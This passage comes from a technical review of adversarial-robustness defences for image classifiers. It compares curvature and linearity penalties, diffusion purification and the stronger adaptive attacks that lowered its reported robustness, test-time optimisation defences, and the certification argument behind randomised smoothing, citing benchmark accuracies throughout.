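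CURE needs two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack, and the team applied it for only 20 epochs to already trained networks. A ResNet-18 reached 81.2% clean and 36.3% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 79.4% and 43.7% after adversarial training. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 83.1% and 41.4%, compared with 87.3% and 45.8%. Most of the protection was real, since an attack that ignores gradients did worse than PGD, as it should on a sound defence, and RobustBench now lists 38.50% robust accuracy for a CURE network with 83.11% clean accuracy. Flattening the loss in one direction gives much, but not all, of the robustness of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that effects beyond the second order, or poorly chosen settings, might explain the remaining gap.

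### Penalising departures from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the error of the linear approximation itself, wherever in the budget it is largest:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ |

This γ is unrelated to the weight in CURE. No change δ within the budget can move the loss by more than |g · δ| + γ(ε, x). The method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), therefore penalises both parts:

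L(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · | g · δ* |

Here δ* is the change at which the linear prediction is most wrong. Finding it takes a search much like PGD, except that each step increases the approximation error instead of the loss.

This search makes LLR much like adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues gave the three terms weights of 2, 4 and 3. Half the objective is therefore at least L(x) + γ + |g · δ*|, which is never less than the loss at the perturbed image x + δ*. Training thus lowers an upper bound on the loss at a perturbed image, whereas adversarial training lowers such a loss directly. The search used ten steps for one CIFAR-10 network and fifteen for the other, more than the seven that Mądry and colleagues used, so LLR saves no computation there.

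The next table shows their comparison on a WideResNet-28-8, with the same smooth activation function in every network. The stronger attack targets each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 restarts.

| Training method | Clean (%) | Robust, 20-step attack (%) | Robust, strongest attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11 | 56.76 | 48.79 |
| CURE | 84.31 | 48.56 | 45.43 |
| TRADES | 87.40 | 51.63 | 49.48 |
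| LLR | 86.83 | 54.24 | 51.13 |

A larger LLR network had 86.28% clean accuracy and 52.81% accuracy under the strongest attack. RobustBench lists 52.84% for its robust accuracy, a rare case in which independent testing confirmed the original figure. The original TRADES network has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy on the same list, so LLR performed about as well as TRADES. The best adversarially trained network of 2019, which used extra training images, reached 59.53% robust accuracy.

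LLR's robustness depends on its search. Cutting the search from two steps to one raised an LLR network's clean accuracy from 90.46% to 93.03% but lowered its robust accuracy from 44.50% to 1.60%. Adversarial training had no robust accuracy with either one or two steps, so the linearity penalty does allow a shorter search. This mattered most on ImageNet, where LLR with two steps took 7 hours on 128 specialised processors and adversarial training with 30 steps took 36. The LLR network was also more accurate, with 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training, although Qin and colleagues tested on only 1,000 images.

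Later work has used linearity penalties to reduce the computation adversarial training requires. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds one to single-step adversarial training to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse described earlier.

### Comparing the penalties under one protocol

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained networks with each method on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with ten-step PGD. They also estimated a local Lipschitz constant, which measures how much the network's output can change per unit change of the image. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the largest ratio of output change to image change, then averaged these values over the images. The robust accuracy on training images below is the test figure plus their reported train-test gap.

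| Training method | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Robust, training images (%) | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 425.71 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.74 | 21.32 | 25.26 | 28.53 |
| LLR | 91.44 | 22.05 | 26.55 | 94.68 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 93.45 | 26.23 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 88.26 | 28.01 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 91.23 | 13.05 |

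The gradient penalty gave lower clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training. Ten-step PGD is a fairly weak attack, so all the robust accuracy figures are overestimates, but Yang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a stronger attack.

The gradient-penalised network is about as smooth as the adversarially trained one but only half as robust. Smoothness alone is not enough, because an attack succeeds when it can shift the scores by more than the correct class's lead over the next-highest class. Halving every class score, for example, halves the network's sensitivity but also halves that lead, so every prediction stays the same and the network is no more robust. The gradient penalty probably reduced both the sensitivity and the lead.

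Adversarial training and the penalty methods fail for different reasons. Adversarial training resists attack on 93% of the images it has seen but 44% of new ones, so its main problem is generalisation. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 from 48.58% to 52.32%. Networks trained with the gradient penalty or LLR satisfied their penalties but resisted attack on only about a quarter of the images used to compute them, so better generalisation could not have helped much.

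LLR's 22.05% is far below its result on RobustBench. Its high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy here fall between those of Qin and colleagues' one-step and two-step networks, so a weak search or a low penalty weight could explain the result. Yang and colleagues were studying smoothness and generalisation and did not tune each method for its best result, so their table is better evidence about the gradient penalty than about what LLR can achieve.

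### Defences that collapsed under stronger attacks

CURE and LLR lost little under independent testing. Several other attempts to make networks smoother, or to change their internal structure, lost nearly everything. RobustBench lists these results on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | What it changes | Clean (%) | Best-known robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | Trains the Jacobian to look like a natural image | 93.79 | 0.26 |
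| ClusTR | Trains the network to group images of the same class | 91.03 | 0.00 |
| Manifold regularisation | Encourages similar outputs for nearby inputs | 90.84 | 1.35 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 79.28 | 7.40 |

The first three have clean accuracies within four points of an ordinary network's 94.78%, which would be an excellent result if their robustness were real. The Jacobian method controls what the Jacobian looks like rather than its size, so its failure is not direct evidence against penalising the size.

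k-Winners-Take-All is the best-documented case. Tramèr and colleagues examined two ResNet-18 versions, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training, for which the original paper had claimed 13.1% and 50.0% robust accuracy. They plotted the scores around a test image and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. A gradient describes only the plateau it was computed on, so PGD found adversarial examples mostly by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps and recovered the overall slope. After 100 such steps, accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16%.

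The second figure means that the altered activation undid the benefit of adversarial training. If the attack used during training can't find adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combining a new component with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Masked gradients explain many such claims, including those made for seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues surveyed in 2018. These seven masked their gradients through operations without a usable gradient, randomness at test time, or long chains of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. New attacks reduced six of them to at most 9% accuracy and the seventh, tested on handwritten digits, to 55%.

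The problem persisted after evaluation practices improved. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet all thirteen defences in their survey failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites an earlier survey, in which Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the methods they tested for detecting adversarial inputs. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different strategies, so the total is not a failure rate for the whole field. Neither survey tested a plain gradient penalty. But these results show why a robustness figure deserves little weight when only the defence's designers have measured it.

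### Attack-free training since 2024

The strongest evidence for gradient penalties comes from ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, with the ℓ1 gradient penalty and no attacked images. Training took 63% as long as adversarial training with three attack steps, but the network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was lower, at 51.58% against 56.12%. Both networks started from the same kind of pretrained model.

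Earlier gradient penalties had done much worse on large datasets, and the activation function appears to be the main reason. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units of a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, which have similar shapes but no sharp corner, and trained each version both with a gradient penalty and with adversarial training.

| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean (%) | Gradient penalty, robust (%) | Adversarial training, clean (%) | Adversarial training, robust (%) |
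|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the penalty, but by only one or two with adversarial training. In a ReLU network the gradient changes in jumps, so its derivative provides little information about how to reduce it. The penalty also needed an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate. Without them, accuracy collapsed even in smooth networks.

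The remaining difference grows with the budget roughly as the second-order expansion predicts. Adversarial training leads by 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255, so the lead nearly triples the first time the budget doubles and nearly quadruples the second time. The adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255, and one trained for the smaller budgets might lead by more at those budgets. All the experiments used ImageNet, so they don't show how well the penalty would work on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where curvature should matter more.

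Removing the attack also restored little clean accuracy. Swin-B reaches 84.19% with ordinary training, 77.78% with the gradient penalty and 77.20% with adversarial training, so the drops are 6.41 and 6.99 points. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about another 1.5 points. The penalty therefore reduces computation but leaves the trade-off largely unchanged.

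Another experiment trained the network so that its gradients followed the edges in each image, without constraining the size of the gradients. The network reached 76.80% clean and 35.02% robust accuracy. The method resembles the Jacobian method that collapsed on CIFAR-10, but it kept a substantial part of its robustness under AutoAttack.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, avoided input gradients altogether. As an image passes through a ReLU network, each layer sets negative values to zero. The method carries the resulting change at each layer through the remaining layers with their activations removed. This produces directions in which the network's output is especially sensitive, and training penalises the network if a shift along any of them would change its prediction. The method adds about as much computation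 as 2.8 PGD steps, and training takes 8.7 times less computation than adversarial training with 40 steps.

The directions are linked to the success of attacks. When Johnson and Rim removed the matching input directions from AutoAttack's perturbations, the success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

The robustness results are much more limited, and all of them are on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale handwritten digits. The method matched 40-step adversarial training for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 length, and three-step training for up to 2%. Adversarial training was better for larger perturbations. An ordinary network still classified 88.40% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack at 7.5%, so the method matches adversarial training only at perturbation sizes where an ordinary network already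 withstands most attacks.

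## Cleaning or adapting inputs at test time

Some defences act only when an image arrives, by cleaning the image or adjusting the trained classifier to it. Users could keep an accurate classifier they already have, and the defence would not depend on a particular attack because it need not be trained on attacked images. In 2022 the best-known method of this kind, diffusion purification, appeared to beat adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy. Attacks with more accurate gradients have since cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 70% to below 50%, and it falls further if the attacker can submit the same image several times.

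### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, put an existing one in front of an ordinary classifier. Their defence, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the incoming image x, up to a chosen level t* between 0 and 1.
2. Run the diffusion model from t* back to 0 in many small steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise.
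3. Give the result to the classifier.

The noisy image in the first step is

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

where z is Gaussian noise and α shrinks from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. For CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1 and used 100 denoising steps. The added noise then has a standard deviation of about 40 on the 0–255 colour scale, five times the largest change that the attacker can make to any value. The idea is that the noise drowns the perturbation and the diffusion model then restores a natural-looking image without it.

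### Too little noise or too much

Too little noise leaves part of the perturbation in the image, while too much forces the diffusion model to generate the details that identify the object, which may turn a cat into a dog. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move apart as noise increases, which favours a large noise level t*. They also proved an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the original, but this bound grows with t*, which favours a small t*.

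In their experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking near t* = 0.075. But the best t* depends on the attack. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) used a stronger attack and found that robust accuracy kept rising until about t* = 0.2. With denoising shortened to five steps, robust accuracy was 44.77% at t* = 0.1 and 50.43% at t* = 0.2. A defender facing a stronger attack therefore has to add more noise and give up more clean accuracy.

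*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) proposed a way around the conflict. Its method, GDMP, pulls the image back towards the original input during denoising, so that the content survives even with a lot of noise. But the input contains the perturbation, so the pull can restore that too. Lee and Kim tested GDMP on CIFAR-10 with two measures of similarity to the input and with no guidance at all:

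| Guidance during denoising | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 38.44 |
| Mean squared error | 89.96 | 24.06 |
| Structural similarity | 93.75 | 6.88 |

Each gain in clean accuracy came with a much larger loss of robust accuracy.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals, not closer, as its designers supposed. The average ℓ2 distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of that movement is random. When they fixed the random numbers, purification shrank a cloud of slightly different inputs from a radius of about 1.0 to 0.24. This compression protects the classifier because two images that differ only by a small perturbation come out almost the same.

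### How inaccurate gradients inflated the results

Nie and colleagues reported 89.02% clean and 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. In their comparison, the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data had 87.50% and 65.24%. They measured robust accuracy on 512 test images because the attacks were so slow. Their evaluation was careful by the standards of the time. They ran two versions of AutoAttack, one of which averages gradients over 20 random purifications, and kept the lower result. Accuracy was 85.42% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so DiffPure passed one of the usual checks for gradient masking.

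The problem lay in how Nie and colleagues computed the gradients. An attacker needs to know how a small change to the input affects the classifier's loss after 100 denoising steps, each of which runs a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, which takes more memory than most processors have. They instead used the adjoint method, which stores almost nothing and recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation in the opposite direction. The result is exact if the solver's steps are infinitely small. With steps of practical size, numerical errors build up, and the attack follows the gradient of a slightly different process from the one the defence runs. They had checked the method on a one-dimensional example with a known gradient, where the error shrank with the step size, but that gave little assurance about a large network.

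Lee and Kim backpropagated directly through the defence when memory allowed. When it didn't, they computed gradients through a surrogate, a shorter version of the defence that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and used the resulting image against the full defence. They attacked with 200 steps of PGD, averaging over 20 random purifications at each step (EOT). On 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used surrogate gradients.

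The choice of attack also mattered. AutoAttack with the better gradients still left accuracy at 63.60%, so a team that corrected the gradients but kept this standard attack would have missed most of the problem.

Other purifiers had relied on BPDA, with the identity as its approximation of the purifier. Lee and Kim compared BPDA with direct or surrogate gradients on four defences:

| Defence | Robust, BPDA (%) | Robust, better gradients (%) |
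|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| ADP, an earlier purifier based on similar principles | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| DISCO, which predicts clean colour values from local features | 47.18 | 0.00 |

The distances that Yuezhang and Wei measured help explain why BPDA worked so poorly against the diffusion models. The identity is a reasonable approximation of a filter that barely changes the image, but purification changes CIFAR-10 images about three times as much as the attack does.

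Later work confirmed the lower figure. *ADBM* (2024) used PGD with full gradients and many random samples per step, and measured 90.49% clean and 45.83% robust accuracy for DiffPure. This robust accuracy is close to the 44.04% of the first adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and far below the 67.31% of the robust WideResNet-28-10 from 2023.

On ImageNet, the same kind of attack did less damage. With a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, Lee and Kim measured 71.48% clean and 38.71% robust accuracy for DiffPure, compared with 63.86% and 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison. Purification seemed to give nearly the same protection with almost eight points more clean accuracy. However, the ImageNet attack used only 20 steps, and later attacks on similar classifiers revealed much less robustness.

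### Random defences and repeated attempts

DiffPure can give different answers for the same image because it draws new random numbers each time. This randomness makes attacks harder to optimise, but it also means that an attack that fails once may succeed on another try.

Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer* (2024), studied when averaging gradients over random purifications helps an attack. Averaging works well if one perturbation can defeat most of the purifications. If different purifications have different weaknesses, their gradients partly cancel, and the average may point in a direction that defeats few of them. DiffHammer estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. It also combines the gradients at the classifier's input and sends them back through only one purification, which avoids a roughly tenfold increase in computation.

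Wang and colleagues then submitted each attacked image ten times. Suppose the defence misclassifies an attacked image in one run out of ten on average. A single test would usually count the defence as robust on that image, but at least one of ten attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The 65% figure is the one that matters to an attacker who needs only one success, for example to get past a login check.

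The next table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the main evaluations. "One run" is accuracy over single purifications, and "worst of ten" counts an image as robust only if it is classified correctly in all ten runs. The last column uses a majority vote over ten purified copies of each image.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Clean (%) | One run (%) | Worst of ten (%) | Majority of ten (%) |
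|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02 | 70.64 | – | – |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | 90.07 | 46.84 | – | – |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.43 | 51.13 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.98 | 42.54 | 22.66 | – |
| DiffBreak | WideResNet-70-16 | 89.06 | – | 17.19 | 39.45 |

The worst-of-ten figures need a different baseline from the others. Wang and colleagues found that even without an attack, DiffPure classified only 76.56% of images correctly in all ten runs. The attack therefore accounts for the fall from 76.56% to 22.66%, not the whole fall from 90.98%. Comparing 22.66% with a deterministic network's robust accuracy is fair if the attacker can retry freely, but it overstates how often a single attempt succeeds.

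Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), whose *DiffBreak* appears in the last row, found mistakes even in the implementations that were supposed to compute exact gradients. Some used too few random samples, so the gradients were mostly noise. Others could run the diffusion model at slightly different time steps on the forward and backward passes, because of a rounding difference in a standard software library. Attacks on guided purifiers such as GDMP did not account for the input's effect on the guidance. The DiffHammer code also had an error.

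With these mistakes corrected, AutoAttack did about as well as attacks designed for diffusion purification. *DiffAttack* (2023) had reported that general-purpose attacks failed on diffusion purification because of unstable gradients, memory limits and randomness, and its own attack added losses at intermediate denoising steps. When Kassis and colleagues ran all three attacks with corrected gradients, DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy was 39.45% under both AutoAttack and DiffAttack and 38.28% under DiffHammer, a difference of three images out of 256. Conflicting gradients may still make attacks harder, but inaccurate gradients seem to have caused more of the earlier failures.

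Kassis and colleagues also suggest why accurate gradients work so well. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attacker can backpropagate through it to find inputs that steer the denoising towards an image of the wrong class. The usual argument for purification assumes instead that the diffusion model always returns a natural image, whatever it receives.

Majority voting largely removes the incentive to resubmit, since one unlucky run no longer decides the answer. It also raised clean accuracy to 91.02%, but robust accuracy was still below 40%, and each vote needs its own purification. Nie and colleagues measured 10.56 seconds to purify and classify one CIFAR-10 image on a V100 graphics processor, about 190 times the 0.055 seconds the classifier takes alone. Ten votes would raise that factor to about 1,900, and running the copies in parallel would save time without reducing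 the computation.

On ImageNet, Kassis and colleagues purified each image eight times and again used 256 test images. DiffPure with a WideResNet-50-2 had 77.02% clean and 29.69% robust accuracy by majority vote. Its robust accuracy was 12.11% if all eight purified copies had to be classified correctly. RobustBench lists 38.14% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, so the near-tie in Lee and Kim's ImageNet test probably reflects a weak attack. With so few test images, the DiffPure figures could be off by several points, but not by enough to support the original claims.

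### Tests that change the threat model

The attacks described so far stay within the ℓ∞ budget and assume that the attacker does not know the defence's random numbers. Resubmission gives the attacker more attempts but does not allow larger changes to the input. Two lower figures for DiffPure depend on different assumptions, so they are not directly comparable with the 46.84%.

DiffPure is much less robust when the attacker knows its random numbers in advance. According to Yuezhang and Wei, a test by Liu and colleagues with fixed randomness reduced its robust accuracy to 16.8%. Nie and colleagues had earlier replaced the random denoising process with an equivalent deterministic one, and robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. Yuezhang and Wei divide measured robustness into a part that survives when the randomness is fixed, which they regard as genuine,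 and a part that exists only because randomness prevents the attacker from finding the best direction. Averaging over more samples does not remove the second part. If the first part is 16.8 points, then about 30 of the 46.84 points come from randomness, though the 16.8 and 46.84 figures come from different attacks.

Defenders can reply that randomness is part of the defence. Nie and colleagues counted it among the advantages of diffusion models, and a system that draws fresh random numbers for each image can keep them secret. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) accept this for their threat model, in which the attacker knows the whole defence except the state of the random number generator. They treat fixing the seed only as a way to diagnose where the robustness comes from. On that view, 16.8% is not DiffPure's robust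 accuracy. The reply is sound if the attacker gets one attempt. It is much weaker if people can submit the same spam message or image repeatedly, and keeping the random numbers secret does not prevent the majority-vote result of 39.45%.

The second figure comes from a different kind of perturbation. Kassis and colleagues observed that ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels independently, so the changes look like noise and the purifier can easily dilute them. They built an attack from adjustable filters that spread smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. It replaces the ℓ∞ budget with a limit on perceptual distance, which a neural network computes to measure how different two images look. On CIFAR-10, against a majority vote over 128 purified copies, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with another. On ImageNet, where the vote used only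 eight copies, accuracy fell to zero.

That is a serious weakness in practice, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ budget. But it is not a reason to prefer adversarial training, because the same attack reduced accuracy to 0.78% when Kassis and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier.

Other changes of threat model favour purification, because a diffusion model, unlike a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks, has no particular budget built into it. Nie and colleagues compared the two using a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and with an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them:

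| Defence | ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) | ℓ2 1.0 (%) | Shifted pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| DiffPure | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

The figures in the DiffPure row are probably all too high because they depend on the same inaccurate gradients. At the smaller ℓ2 budget of 0.5, though, the original result has held up in a single run. Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% and Lee and Kim measured 79.45%, compared with 83.75% to 86.14% for three networks of similar size adversarially trained for ℓ2. Wang and colleagues later found 74.49% on a larger classifier, or 41.41% if all ten runs had to be correct. Purification therefore seems to protect against a wider range of small perturbations than ℓ∞ training does, but less well than training against the type of perturbation used in the attack.

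### Newer purifiers

Lee and Kim proposed an improved purifier along with their stronger attack. It purifies the image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and averages over ten runs. With a WideResNet-28-10, it reached 90.16% clean and 55.82% robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Its robust accuracy was nine points higher than DiffPure's under the same attack. An adversarially trained network had about 2.7 points less clean accuracy (87.51%) but about ten points more robust accuracy (66.01%, under a 20-step PGD attack). The new purifier also needs about 4,700 denoising steps per image, 47 times as many as DiffPure.

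Other designs drop the fixed sequence of adding and removing noise. Likelihood maximisation adjusts the image directly until it scores as more typical of natural images under the diffusion model. Wang and colleagues tested it on 512 CIFAR-10 images, where its clean accuracy was 87.77%. Its robust accuracy in an average run was 55.27% under BPDA, 17.99% under PGD and 16.15% under DiffHammer, so it was much weaker than DiffPure.

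MimicDiffusion originally reported the most impressive result, 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, which is close to the clean accuracy of the best robust networks. It generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process, so no part of the perturbation passes directly into the new image. But the guidance is itself a gradient, and an attacker has to differentiate it. Standard software does not do this by default, so the original attack had no meaningful gradient to follow. Kassis and colleagues enabled the missing derivatives and found 25.78% robust accuracy by majority vote over 128 copies, and 2.73% if all 128 had to be classified correctly.

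Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, address the conflict over t* directly. Their method denoises the image at two or three noise levels and combines the results. With two levels, the target is

u = u_coarse + γ · (u_fine − u_coarse)

Here u_coarse is the result from the higher noise level, which removes more of the perturbation, and u_fine is the result from the lower level, which keeps more detail. The weight γ sets how much detail to restore. The method moves the image towards this target, computes a new target and repeats. Wesego and Rooshenas report better robust accuracy than earlier purifiers against several adaptive ℓ∞ attacks, including DiffBreak's. They report less success against ℓ2 attacks unless they add a term that makes the noise levels agree.

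They also warn that an attack on such a purifier must differentiate through every update, including the gradients computed inside it, or the evaluation will greatly overestimate robustness. Their own evaluation does this, which improves on how DiffPure and MimicDiffusion were tested. The defender still has to tune a compromise between noise levels, and their experiments favoured different values of γ for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. An attacker can choose which of these attacks to use after the defender has set γ.

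Reducing the computation needed to clean inputs has proved easier than removing the conflict between robustness and accuracy. *ADBM* found that using fewer steps in a deterministic denoising process reduces robustness little and clean accuracy only slightly. However, at 100 steps that process already had lower robust accuracy than the random one (41.21% against 45.83%), though its clean accuracy was higher, at 93.50%. TARO increases computation, since every update runs the diffusion model two or three times.

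### Optimising the defence for each input

Purifiers belong to a larger group of defences that run optimisation at test time. Croce and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of these, some of which change the image and others the model's internal activations. The table covers the eight they tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and its last column gives inference time as a multiple of the base classifier's.

| What the defence does for each input | Reported (%) | Re-tested (%) | Base classifier alone (%) | Inference time |
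|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF: lets features settle towards a stable point | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
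| Makes the image look unattacked to a detector | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Restores structure typical of natural images | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| ADP: removes noise with a generative model | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

Every published figure was too high. Four of the defences made an already robust classifier less robust, and one had no effect. The remaining three improved weak classifiers, but only ADP did so by more than a few points. Croce and colleagues tested the ninth defence, which corrects activations layer by layer, at the smaller budget of 2/255. Its accuracy fell from 34.5% under the original style of attack to 5.6%.

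The defence that raises confidence in the predicted class is the simplest example of a method that scores well without improving robustness. Raising confidence doesn't change the prediction, so the same images still fool the classifier. But it flattens the loss around each image, which weakens attacks that rely on the loss or on confidence scores. An attack that used only the predicted labels reduced both the defended and undefended classifiers to 66.6% accuracy.

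SODEF takes the features that a robust classifier extracts and lets them change according to a differential equation designed to have stable resting points. If a perturbation shifts the features slightly, they should drift back to the same resting point, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. SODEF's designers reported that adding it to a TRADES network raised robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%.

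SODEF's apparent robustness gain came from two faults in the attacks. Its designers ran AutoAttack on the base classifier rather than SODEF, then tested SODEF on the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example, so most of the test images were clean. Croce and colleagues instead transferred the strongest perturbation found for every image, whether or not it had fooled the base classifier. SODEF's accuracy was then 52.2% on 1,000 images, below the base classifier's 53.9%.

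Lee and Kim found that computing attack gradients with the adjoint method had inflated DiffPure's results. Attacks on SODEF, a 2021 defence, had used the same method. AutoAttack with direct gradients reduced SODEF's accuracy to 49.28%, 4.4 points below the same base classifier without SODEF. SODEF also fell below its base classifier on RobustBench, where it used a stronger network.

Diffusion purification can also lower robust accuracy when the base classifier is already robust. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure and adversarial training worked better together than separately. But under Lee and Kim's attack, a TRADES network had 55.32% robust accuracy alone and 54.02% behind a purifier with t* = 0.1. A stronger adversarially trained network fell from 69.03% to 58.24%. Wang and colleagues tested three purifiers with each of two robust classifiers. Under the strongest of several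 attacks, five of the six combinations had lower average accuracy than the classifier alone, and the sixth matched it.

A likely reason is that purification disturbs the image more than the attack does. Yuezhang and Wei found that after purification, the largest change to any colour value in a CIFAR-10 image averaged about 80 on the 0–255 scale. Adversarial training had prepared these classifiers for changes of at most eight.

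## Averaging predictions over random noise

Purification came with no proof of robustness, so each better attack could lower its measured robustness. Randomised smoothing also classifies noisy copies of an image, but it guarantees that no perturbation below a computed size can change the prediction. This guarantee is useful for small ℓ2 perturbations, but at the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 it covers few images, and the required noise lowers clean accuracy far more than adversarial training does.

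### How a vote gives a guarantee

Smoothing turns a base classifier f into a new classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + z) = c ), with z drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on each colour value, with colours scaled to run from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the top label to a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then g keeps that label under every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

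R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For example, if σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and the certified radius R is about 0.5.

The proof asks how much damage a perturbation δ could do in the worst case. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The top label loses the most votes if f gives it only in the places where the original cloud is densest compared with the shifted one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, those places form a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The top label's share after the shift is then

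Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with the same p loses fewer votes or equally many. The argument assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because for every longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same p would yield a smoothed classifier that changes its answer. But a particular classifier may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. In one of their examples, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere, yet the certified radius can be arbitrarily small.

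Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that is too high with a probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise abstain.

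Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only about 99.993%, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

### Why a larger radius lowers accuracy

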